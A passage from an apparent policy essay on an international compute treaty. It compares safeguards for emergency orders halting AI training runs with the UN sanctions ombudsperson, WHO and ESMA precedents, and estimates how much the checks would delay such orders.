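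The Security Council faced a similar problem when it froze the assets of suspected terrorists on the basis of secret information. In 2008, the EU's top court struck down the EU's measures against one of them, Yassin Abdullah Kadi. The following year, the Council created an independent ombudsperson, who can examine some of the secret evidence if governments agree to share it. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name from the main list has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole sanctions committee opposes it or a member refers the matter to the Council. The ombudsperson therefore has considerable influence despite having no formal power to overrule states. But the process usually takes more than half a year, longer than a 180-day order would last, so a compute treaty would need to appoint its reviewers and clear them to see secret evidence in advance.

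### Would the safeguards make the body too slow?

With all these checks, the body might be no faster than the governments it was meant to outpace, depending on when the checks happen.

| Check | When it happens | Delay before the order |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of interest, staggered terms, funding rules | Before any emergency | None |
| Repeating the developer's experiment | Before the order | Up to 4 days |
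| Committee vote with a regional quorum | Before the order | 1 to 2 days |
| Written reasons | Before the order | 1 day |
| Second panel's opinion | Within 30 days of the order | None |
| Challenge, report, later assessment | After the order | None |

The total is about a week. Two days for a vote is realistic, since WHO convened its emergency committee within 48 hours, though it could draw on a roster of experts. ESMA had to consult and give reasons before it halved the short-selling threshold, and still acted while the market was falling.

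Waiting a week matters little if the problem is gradual drift. If progress is sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by about 3.5% in that time. Waiting matters more after a sudden jump, because a company with ten thousand chips could perform 6×10^24 FLOP in seven days, enough to finish a run that the order would have stopped. The director-general could therefore sign an order for the first week on the existing evidence, and the order would lapse unless the body completed the checks. Companies would lose at most seven days if the finding failed.

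Safeguards that let people see a decision take less time than safeguards that let people block it, so drafters should use blocking powers sparingly. But the aviation case is a reason not to rely on openness alone. The EU's weak position was public before the vote and still prevailed, because the governments that could have changed it had helped to write it.

Checks that come after a decision can also delay it. An official who expects a hostile review, a claim for compensation and perhaps a campaign for their dismissal may wait for better evidence than the treaty requires. The treaty can protect staff from personal liability for honest mistakes and require the body to give reasons for refusing to act as well as for acting. Neither would fully remove the temptation to wait, since a wrong order harms an identifiable party who can challenge it, while the harm from failing to issue a needed order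 may not appear for years.
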